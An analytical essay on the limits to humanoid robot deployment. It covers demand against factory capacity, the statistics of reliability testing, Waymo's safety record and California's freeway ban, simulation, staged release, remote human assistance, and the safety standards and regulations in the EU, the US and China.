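The spread of robots today seems to be limited more by how useful they are than by how many factories can make. The average price fell by about a fifth, and most of the robots went to performers, teachers and researchers. If buyers with work to be done were competing for scarce robots, prices would probably be rising and most shipments would be going to factories and warehouses. Li (2026) similarly concludes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production has exceeded proven demand.

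UBTECH's figures support the same conclusion. 廖 reports that the company could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025, but it sold only 1,079 full-size ones that year. In the first half of 2026 it shipped about 1,000, a third of what that capacity would allow. Its real capacity may be lower, since a new production line rarely runs at its stated rate. Shipments may also soon catch up with capacity, since UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its factory robot from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000 and rose to third place in the third quarter.

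This supports Cotra's view that AI holds robots back more than hardware does, though Tesla is a partial exception. Its robot's hand is hard to make and wears out quickly, which slows production and makes the robot less useful, and a better control policy would help with only some of these problems.

Factory output would limit the spread of robots soon after they became useful. The industry's pace of 64,000 robots a year is tiny compared with the number of people who do physical work, and a few large employers could buy a whole year's output.

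Shipment counts won't show when that happens, because a robot used for trade-show demonstrations counts the same as one working in a warehouse. Hours worked per robot would be much more informative. UBTECH's 2025 sales brought in about 820 million yuan, or roughly $110,000 per robot including services. If such a robot lasts three years, works half as fast as a person and runs 2,000 hours a year, like someone on a single shift, it costs about $37 for each hour of human work it replaces, before power, repairs and supervision. That is far more than a factory worker in China costs. At 20 hours a day, every day, the cost falls to about $10. If a maker published these hours, how often people had to step in and how long the hands lasted, buyers could tell whether its robots were worth buying.

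Repeat orders would be the next best evidence. A company's first order of ten robots may come from its innovation budget, but a manager who has run ten for a year and then orders 500 has probably found that they are worth their cost. Renewed rentals would show the same thing sooner, since customers can return rented robots. If prices then started to rise and buyers had to wait months for delivery, factories and parts suppliers would have become the tighter limit on how fast robots spread.

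## How much real-world testing reliability demands

Before buyers and regulators let large numbers of robots work near people, they want to know how often the robots fail. The most direct way to find out is to watch them work and count the failures, which takes a long time when failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through one attempt is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean run, testers usually look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

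(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right side is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

After n attempts without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at a higher rate at least 95% of such tests would have included a failure. Showing that the failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p consecutive attempts without a failure. The table applies this to one robot that makes an attempt every two minutes, 20 hours a day.

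| Success rate to show | Clean attempts needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | Half a day |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 5 days |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 50 days |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 500 days |

Each failure during the test raises the number of attempts needed. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so a tester who wants to show 99.9% reliability and sees one failure needs about 4,700 attempts in total.

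Research tests are much smaller, often around 100 trials. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 trials, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and for MolmoBot's 120 trials it is about 7. Tests of this size can show that one training method is much better than another. But even a perfect score in 100 trials would show only that the robot fails less than 3% of the time, so it could still fail 15 times in a day of 500 picks.

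Most of those failures would be a nuisance, like a dropped cup. Failures that injure people have to be far rarer, and testing one robot would take too long to confirm that they are.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The paper treats each mile as one attempt, so the cars would need to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

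That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, some deaths would be likely in a long test, and it would have to run until there were enough of them to distinguish a rate of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same 100 cars. A larger difference would take fewer miles to detect, but by the same formula, even a halved death rate would take more than a billion.

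Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone.

### The same calculation for a robot

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a household robot causes less than one harmful failure per 10 million hours of work (an invented standard). By the rule of three, that takes 30 million hours without a harmful failure. If each robot works 20 hours a day, the time depends on how many robots there are:

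| Robots in the test | Time to reach 30 million hours |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41 years |
| 1,000 | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 150 days |
| 100,000 | 15 days |

One harmful failure per 10 million hours is not an especially strict standard. A million robots working 20 hours a day would work 7.3 billion hours a year, and at that rate they would still cause 730 harmful failures a year.

Testing in parallel saves time only if the robots already exist. Ten thousand humanoids is well over half of what the industry shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and would cost nearly $300 million at that year's average price. A company would also have to find 10,000 realistic places to test them. If those places are people's homes, the test exposes the public to the risk it is meant to measure.

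Testing a large fleet for a short time also can't show what happens as robots age. In the 150-day test, each robot works only 3,000 hours, so a gear that tends to break after 5,000 hours would probably pass. The rule of three assumes that a failure is equally likely in every hour, which is reasonable for many software mistakes but not for parts that wear out.

### When old evidence stops counting

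The calculation also assumes that the machine and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about RAND's argument in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list.

Developers update robot policies often. If a company releases a new policy every month, 10,000 robots collect 6 million hours with each version. Those hours alone could show only that the version causes less than one harmful failure per 2 million hours, which is five times weaker than the regulator's standard. The company would need 50,000 robots to show that each monthly version meets the standard using only its own hours.

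An update rarely changes everything, so some of the old evidence still counts, but it is hard to say how much. The update that made some Waymo cars set off too early near school buses changed only how they predicted what other road users would do.

Moving a robot to a new setting has a similar effect. Thirty million incident-free hours in warehouses provide very little evidence of how a robot will behave around toddlers, pets and wet kitchen floors. The company can't simply add warehouse hours to home hours and apply the rule to the total, though it might not need to start from zero.

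### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless cars have the longest record of any robots that work among the public. Google began testing the cars that became Waymo's in 2009. In 2020, eleven years later, cars with nobody at the wheel covered only about 74,000 miles in Phoenix. The total then grew quickly:

| When | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| February 2023, as reported by Waymo (2023) | 1 million |
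| End of December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| End of March 2026, as reported by Waymo (2026) | More than 220 million |
| End of June 2026 | 271.3 million |

The cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would need more than four years to cover that distance.

Waymo had over 1,500 cars in June 2025, according to figures from *Time* quoted by Boing Boing (2025). In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000, which is the best public guide to the size of its fleet. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company operated in 13 areas by November 2026, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo took 17 years from its first tests to get that far.

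In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison between its cars and human drivers that covers all 271 million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes the figures for human drivers from the places where its cars operate, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58, a gap much too large to be chance.

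The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data. An independent study by IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, also found a large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police.

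Many of the remaining crashes also involved serious mistakes by other drivers, according to a review of 78 crashes in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The crashes happened over seven months, and in each one somebody was hurt or an airbag opened.

A harder problem is that the 271 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that frequent changes to the cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, and that recent miles carry the most weight because there are more of them. More than a third of the total comes from 2026.

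Recent data from California show no sign that newer versions are worse. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's collisions in the state fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18% further. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable figures. The count includes any contact, however slight.

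### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. At least two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo by June 2026.

In January 2025, a Waymo had stopped at a red light in San Francisco when another car hit it from behind at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person, according to a summary on SegmentFault. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner, according to the crash report to NHTSA. The rider fell into the road, where another car hit them and drove off. Boing Boing reports that the crash was fatal.

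A third death came after the period covered by Waymo's data. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

None of these descriptions suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But leaving such deaths out would be fair only if the human death rate also left out deaths that the driver didn't cause. That would lower the human rate, and Waymo would need more miles to show that it could match that rate.

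If the first two deaths count, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and dividing by 271 million miles gives an upper limit of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. So Waymo's record can't rule out a death rate twice RAND's figure for human drivers. It is also consistent with a rate only an eighth of RAND's figure.

Even this comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. RAND's figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while this calculation counts every death in a crash that involved a Waymo. A comparable figure for human drivers would count a death in a two-car crash once for each car, and would be higher. Waymo acknowledges it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and groups them with serious injuries instead.

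### Why Waymo left the freeways twice in 2026

The human figures in Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them. The company's most serious regulatory trouble has also involved freeways.

Waymo started offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. It later offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In May 2026, it stopped freeway rides everywhere after several cars drove into construction zones. It then recalled the cars and updated their software to handle construction and emergency closures better, as reported by Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. The cars began to return to freeways in late July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

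The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, restricting both its permit to carry the public and its permit for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

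Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country. It says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Sataua reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless rides on ordinary streets continue. California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. No return had been reported by early December.

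This is consistent with the crash figures for city streets, but those figures are little help in predicting safety on a different kind of road. A low average crash rate also doesn't protect a road crew if the cars handle construction closures badly.

The Burlingame incident also shows how the rule of three can mislead. The three cars ran similar software and met the same closure, so their mistakes were not independent. A fleet whose cars share a weakness can drive for months without trouble and then fail several times in one place. The incident happened about 14 weeks after the return to freeways, so a test lasting a few weeks might have missed the problem.

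The first suspension reduced Waymo's ridership only temporarily. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June, then reached a record in September, after the cars had started returning to freeways.

### Testing in simulation

Developers would save a lot of time if they could do most of this testing in a simulator. Waymo has rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also uses a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road as a standard for its software to beat.

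These tests can repeat dangerous situations that a real car might encounter once in millions of miles. But the crashes in Chandler all involved human drivers, so they exclude any that only a driverless car would cause.

To see what simulation can and can't replace, it helps to split the failure rate by situation:

failure rate = Σ_s (f_s × p_s)

Here f_s is how often situation s comes up per hour, p_s is the chance that the robot fails when it does, and Σ_s means adding up over all situations. Real-world records can supply f_s, and a simulator can estimate p_s. Suppose a child runs in front of a robot once every 1,000 hours, and the robot fails to stop in time once in 10,000 such cases (both numbers are invented). This situation adds one harmful failure per 10 million hours. Confirming directly that the rate is no higher would take 30 million real hours without such a failure, but if the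 simulator is accurate, 30,000 simulated attempts without a failure would be enough.

The sum includes only situations that somebody thought to simulate. The rule of three also applies to the rest. If robots work for n hours without meeting a new kind of situation, new kinds come up less than about 3/n times an hour. If one new situation in 100 leads to harm (another invented figure), the robots would need 300,000 hours without a new kind of situation to show that unforeseen situations cause less than one harmful failure per 10 million hours. That is a hundredth of 30 million, but it would still take 100 robots 150 days. Each new kind of situation they met would extend the test.

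All of this depends on the simulator predicting real results, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, cloth tasks had almost exactly the same order of difficulty in one simulator as on the real robot, but robots were much worse at opening doors and turning a block in the hand in the real world than in simulation.

Simulators can therefore be good at showing which tasks are difficult, but the success rates they predict are less dependable. None of these experiments had nearly enough real trials to check whether a simulator can predict a failure that happens once in a million attempts.

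Waymo comes closest to having that evidence. It says it evaluates every new version against set criteria before release, then uses the crash data to check that process. Its low crash rates suggest the process works on city streets, though they don't show how much simulation contributed. The software update for construction zones presumably went through the same process, but cars still drove into closures afterwards.

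A developer could provide better evidence by publishing, before a release, the failure rate its simulator predicts for each situation, and then comparing those predictions with the actual failure rates. If the predictions were accurate over many releases and in new places, regulators would have a reason to accept fewer hours of real-world testing for the next release.

### Counting smaller failures

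Testers can also save time by counting less serious but more common events. On US roads in 2013, crashes caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they match that rate, which would take 100 cars about two months. This is why Waymo's figures are already convincing for injuries but not for deaths.

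Using injuries to predict deaths assumes that driverless cars have as many injuries per death as human drivers, which may not be true. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Because the mix of crashes is different, the share that are fatal could differ too.

Robots could record many kinds of smaller failure, such as dropping something, gripping too hard or coming too close to a person. Suppose one dropped object in 1,000 injures somebody. To show that drops cause less than one injury per 10 million hours, a company would need to establish that its robots drop less than one object per 10,000 hours. That takes 30,000 hours without a drop, or 15 days for 100 robots.

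But someone would first have to show that only one drop in 1,000 causes an injury. That would be hard because injuries are rare and because the rate would change if the robots carried kettles instead of towels.

Smaller failures are useful evidence even when nobody can convert them into an injury rate. California restricted Waymo because its cars kept entering construction zones, without waiting for one to hit a worker.

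### Releasing robots in stages

A company can start with a few robots in low-risk places and add more as the evidence builds up. Suppose it starts with 100 robots working 20 hours a day and doubles the fleet every three months, as long as they cause no harmful failures. The fleet would reach 30 million operating hours in about 22 months, by which time it would have 12,800 robots. A fleet that stayed at 100 robots would take 41 years to reach the same total.

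Staged release also shortens the delay caused by later setbacks. If the company had 12,800 robots when it replaced the policy and had to restart the count, they could collect another 30 million hours in about four months.

But people outside the company share the risk of each stage. If the robots have worked n hours without a harmful failure and the next stage adds m more, the rule of three shows only that the expected number of harmful failures in that stage is below 3m/n. In this example, that limit is six for the second stage and falls to about three for later ones. The true number may be close to zero, but a regulator can't be sure of that, so it makes sense to start with light, slow robots or in places without children, so that a failure is less likely to cause serious harm.

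California approves driverless cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies had the first permit, six had received the second and only Waymo had the third.

Each expansion also takes time. The DMV approved a larger area for Waymo in November 2025, according to Waymo's request for approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC (2026) issued its decision on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's. The wider area covers 18 counties, and Hubbard reports that Waymo plans to expand into it gradually.

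Dividing a release by setting also lets a regulator reverse part of it. California could take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways while leaving them on city streets, where they have a much stronger record.

### Help from people at a distance

Companies can also release robots before they can handle every situation, if they can stop and ask a person for help. Waymo's cars can contact remote staff, who give them information about unusual situations. Hubbard reports that the cars stopped for this help 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026. That is about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides.

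Handling these stops takes surprisingly little labour. There are about 1,760 a day, and if each took five minutes of someone's time (an invented figure), about 18 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them. But the number of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the work grows as the cars drive more miles.

Robots that handle objects might need help much more often. If each of 10,000 robots needed five minutes of help every hour, about 830 people would have to be helping at any moment. The company would save testing time, but it would have to pay these helpers until the policy improved.

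Remote help also works only if the robot detects that it has a problem and can wait safely. A car that doesn't detect a closed lane won't request help. A wheeled robot in a warehouse can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid carrying a hot pan or halfway down a staircase may not be able to.

Reimer told Sataua that people do a lot of work behind the scenes of a driverless service. Waymo's crash rates reflect the work of both the cars and their remote staff, so a company that wanted to expand by giving each robot less human help would need new evidence that the robots were still safe.

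## Safety approval and installation at each site

Even after a robot does well in tests, its maker has to meet safety rules before it can work near people, and each buyer has to show that it is safe in their building, with the machines, traffic and staff there. Robots that balance are especially hard to approve, because switching them off can be dangerous.

### Why a walking robot can't simply be switched off

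Cutting power to a malfunctioning robot arm that is bolted to the floor usually makes it safe. But a humanoid without power falls over, and the fall may do more harm than the problem that prompted the stop, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains. If a 68-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 530 joules, as much as a 5.4-kilogram bowling ball dropped from ten metres.

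Agility's *Built for the Real World* describes how the company dealt with this in Digit, its humanoid for factories and warehouses. The third version had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Later versions carry a separate safety computer on board, which steps in if the main software makes a bad decision. They also have a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep power until the robot has come to a controlled halt.

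A controlled stop needs working motors, sensors and balance software, so it may fail if one of these caused the problem. Agility therefore kept every Digit robot it deployed behind barriers. In September 2026, it unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article adds that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

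### What the safety standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install the robots.

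The new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function reduces a danger, for example by stopping an arm when somebody comes close. The revision also sorts robots into two classes, sets a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

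Under the revised standard, an installer can approve only a complete application as collaborative, meaning that people can safely work beside it, IDEC explains. The application includes the robot, its tool, the objects it handles, the task program and any supporting machinery. Many sellers call their robots collaborative, but a maker can't approve an arm once for every use, because an arm that is safe when it hands over a sponge may be dangerous when it carries a knife.

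ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. According to MTA, a British manufacturing trade body, the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, described this gap and noted that companies were already using such machines.

The new standard would cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It would apply only in workplaces that keep the public out, so it would not cover humanoids in shops or homes. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on installing these robots.

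By June 2026, Part 1 was a committee draft and still needed at least one wider vote. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). If the work stays on schedule, Part 1 will appear in mid-2028, about six months after the jump in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine. Many of the new factories would still be under construction at that point.

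Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet. A study group of the engineering association IEEE spent 18 months looking for gaps in existing standards and called for new ways to test stability and falls, according to the group's chair, Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*.

### The law in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to assess a machine's risks before selling it, including risks that could arise from intended changes in its behaviour. A machine that learns or acts autonomously must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in ways that could create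 a hazard, even while it is learning. The machine must also keep data on its safety decisions for one year and a log of its safety software versions for five years.

Makers can approve most machines themselves. Six categories need an outside assessor, and two of those cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Outside assessment applies only to the safety functions, so a robot that uses machine learning to walk or pack boxes doesn't need it if a separate, conventional system keeps people safe. But one that relies on AI to detect people, as Digit 5 does, might need it.

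That depends on what "self-evolving" means, which the law doesn't define. Intertek (2025), a testing company, explains that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also those that finish learning before sale and then stay fixed. Most AI in machines is fixed in this way. Guidance on the AI requirements was still pending in April 2026, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

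Under an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery, so a maker should need one assessment instead of two, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The amendment did not change the January 2027 date, but the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A company that designs a robot to meet the January 2027 rules may therefore have to change it about 18 months later.

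Robot standards in the United States are voluntary, so Agility could put its Digit robot to work in 2023, years before the standard for balancing robots was due. Companies still have to satisfy OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, Part 3 of the American standard for industrial mobile robots, which dates from 2026, sets out what users must do to operate the robots safely at their own sites.

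China is writing rules for robots while promoting their deployment. In August 2026, the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In June, the ministry helped launch a programme that aims for regular use in typical workplaces by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000.

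On 2 December, the ministry announced plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, Xinhua reports. The ministry gave the public a week to comment. The planned ethics standard would require humanoids to remind people that they are robots and to ask before any intimate physical contact. The standards have yet to be written, so makers don't know the exact requirements.

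An American company can start sooner but is less certain what a regulator will accept after an accident. European rules are stricter about AI that protects people, and China could end up with the most detailed requirements for humanoids.

### What a buyer has to do at one site

Work at each site starts with a risk assessment. The buyer or integrator lists what the robot will do, who might come near it and how people might misuse it, then estimates how likely and how serious each kind of harm would be. A humanoid can fall in any direction, so the assessment has to cover everything within its height and reach, including stairs and any shelves it could knock over.

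NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* advertises that Digit can work in buildings made for people "without costly facility modification", but every Digit deployed before the fifth version needed barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

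The robot also has to work with other equipment. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory, Digit carries baskets from a press to a conveyor. Somebody has to make sure the robot picks up each basket only when it is ready and responds correctly when the conveyor stops. Under the EU rules, machines arranged and controlled to work as a single unit count as one machine, and their safety controls have to work across all of it. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Fortune (2024) that Digit also has to work with a customer's computer systems.

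Staff then need training in how to stop the robot, when to stay clear and how to restart it. Digit comes with a handheld control for this. In the EU, makers of autonomous mobile machines can provide for a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop the machine or move it to a safe position, according to CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers.

A trial shows whether the installation works during real shifts. The buyer also has to arrange repairs, because parts such as hands wear out and a broken humanoid may need lifting off the floor. EU law requires machines too heavy to move by hand to have attachments for lifting gear or a shape that suits such gear.

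Figures from Agility, which sells the Digit robot, give a rough idea of the pace and cost of installation. Digit worked at Amazon in 2023, and by September 2026 it was in nine customer facilities, including those of Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company. That is about three new sites a year. The robots had worked more than 65,000 hours in total, equal to about 32 robots working 2,000 hours each. Agility's revenue in 2025 was about $1.8 million, or $200,000 per site if all nine were already customers. These figures exclude what customers spent on preparation, and they reflect slow early sales as well as installation time.

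A more general robot would shorten some of the work:

| Step | Does it repeat at every site? | What a more general robot would change |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | Yes, though similar sites can reuse much of it | Could take longer, because the robot can do more things |
| Adapting the workspace | Yes, unless the robot can safely work without barriers | Fewer special shelves, bins and fixtures |
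| Connecting machines | Yes | Less custom software if the robot can press buttons and read screens |
| Training staff | Yes | Little, because people still have to know how to stop it |
| Running a trial | Yes | Less time spent teaching the task |
| Arranging repair | Once per region, if sites share technicians | Fewer kinds of robot and spare part |

A robot's generality helps least with the risk assessment. A robot that can do any task is valuable because its owner can give it a new one at short notice, but the EU rules require a defined task, and under the revised ISO 10218 the task program is part of what an installer approves. Owners will get the full benefit only if assessors accept broad task descriptions, such as "moves boxes of up to 20 kilograms anywhere on this floor".

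Installation also costs less per robot at large sites. Suppose preparing a site costs $200,000 and takes one team three months (both numbers are invented). That adds about $1,300 to the cost of each robot at a site with 150 robots, but $40,000 at a site with five, which is more than the average humanoid cost in 2026. Installing a million robots at sites of 50 each would require preparing 20,000 sites, which 5,000 teams could do in a year. That is far fewer people than the factories would need, so a shortage of installers could delay some buyers but probably wouldn't hold back the whole industry for long.

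### Whether demand would shorten approval

People who expect robots to spread quickly can argue that these costs are small compared with the gain. If each robot saved its owner $20,000 a year (also an invented figure), the site with 150 robots would recover its $200,000 in less than a month, although the site with five would need two years. A manufacturer pays to approve a design only once, so the cost per robot falls as sales grow. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that assessing a machine under two EU laws would have cost a typical small firm up to €600,000 in the first year. That is up to €6,000 per robot for a firm that sells 100 and €60 for one that sells 10,000.

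They can also point out that governments change rules that get in the way, as the EU did with the Digital Omnibus. German chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised company bosses he would push to exempt industry from the AI Act where possible, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026, and it took effect less than three months later. Nobody was desperate for robots yet, so a boom could bring much stronger pressure to change the rules.

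But the amendment was limited. It removed a duplicate assessment and gave the Commission until 2028 to move the AI requirements into another law. Manufacturers also asked to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements, but in April the Commission said it foresaw no delay. An article in Social Europe criticized even the limited change, arguing that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and that workers could die if it fails.

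The opposing view is that moving too fast could lead to an accident that sets the whole industry back. This could happen under EU law, because the Commission can require outside assessment for a whole category of machine if the category poses a serious risk and similar serious accidents keep happening.

Regulators don't always respond quickly to accidents with familiar machines. At the expert group's April meeting, France objected to a 2013 safety standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on accidents in which mowers overturned. Some other countries also wanted stricter stability requirements, but the Commission kept the subject on the agenda for the next meeting.

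The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly accidents can delay a product. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane. The US regulator kept it grounded for 20 months, even though airlines had thousands on order. Other airliners kept flying, so the accidents set back one model and its maker much more than they set back aviation as a whole.

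Humanoid makers might fare worse. Aviation regulators had detailed standards and could trace the crashes to a particular design. If a humanoid fell on a child in 2027, a careful maker would have no finished standard for balancing robots that it could use to show that its own were different. EU law lists missing standards and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology among the reasons for requiring outside assessment of a whole category of risky machines. Buyers might also switch to robots with stable wheeled bases, which would slow the spread of humanoids while other robots continued to spread.

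## Whether robots that build robots would remove the limits

A factory staffed only by robots would have few people to protect, so it could skip much of the safety work that slows robots elsewhere. If it also made robots, it could supply its own workers. Denain and Rivière left this feedback loop out of their forecast, and Todd expected it to matter little until human workers became hard to find.

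In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek explains that land limited output for most of history, and that the supply of workers became the limit after the Industrial Revolution. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear. Basic growth models predict that growth would then accelerate, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, though other shortages could still slow it.

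### Forethought's argument

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical output to start rising before robots are very capable, because AI could direct human workers. An AI might follow a worker's job through a phone's camera and microphone and give advice, while other AI systems reorganise the whole factory.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers could become twice as productive, since the best people in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management could add a factor of three, roughly the lead that top firms have. People who lost desk jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

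The management factor looks too high for factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on the same question, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses a much smaller one. A plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. Better instructions also can't make a furnace that already runs day and night produce ten times as much steel.

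In Forethought's next stage, robots replace human manual labor. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots and similar machines could first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Later doublings would be faster because robots get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the existing robots can double their number in half the time. Judging by cost records from other industries, the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

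Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each and the next three three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of nine years at a constant pace. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because rats can double their numbers in six weeks and fruit flies in days. The comparison is very loose, because expanding robot production also requires building mines.

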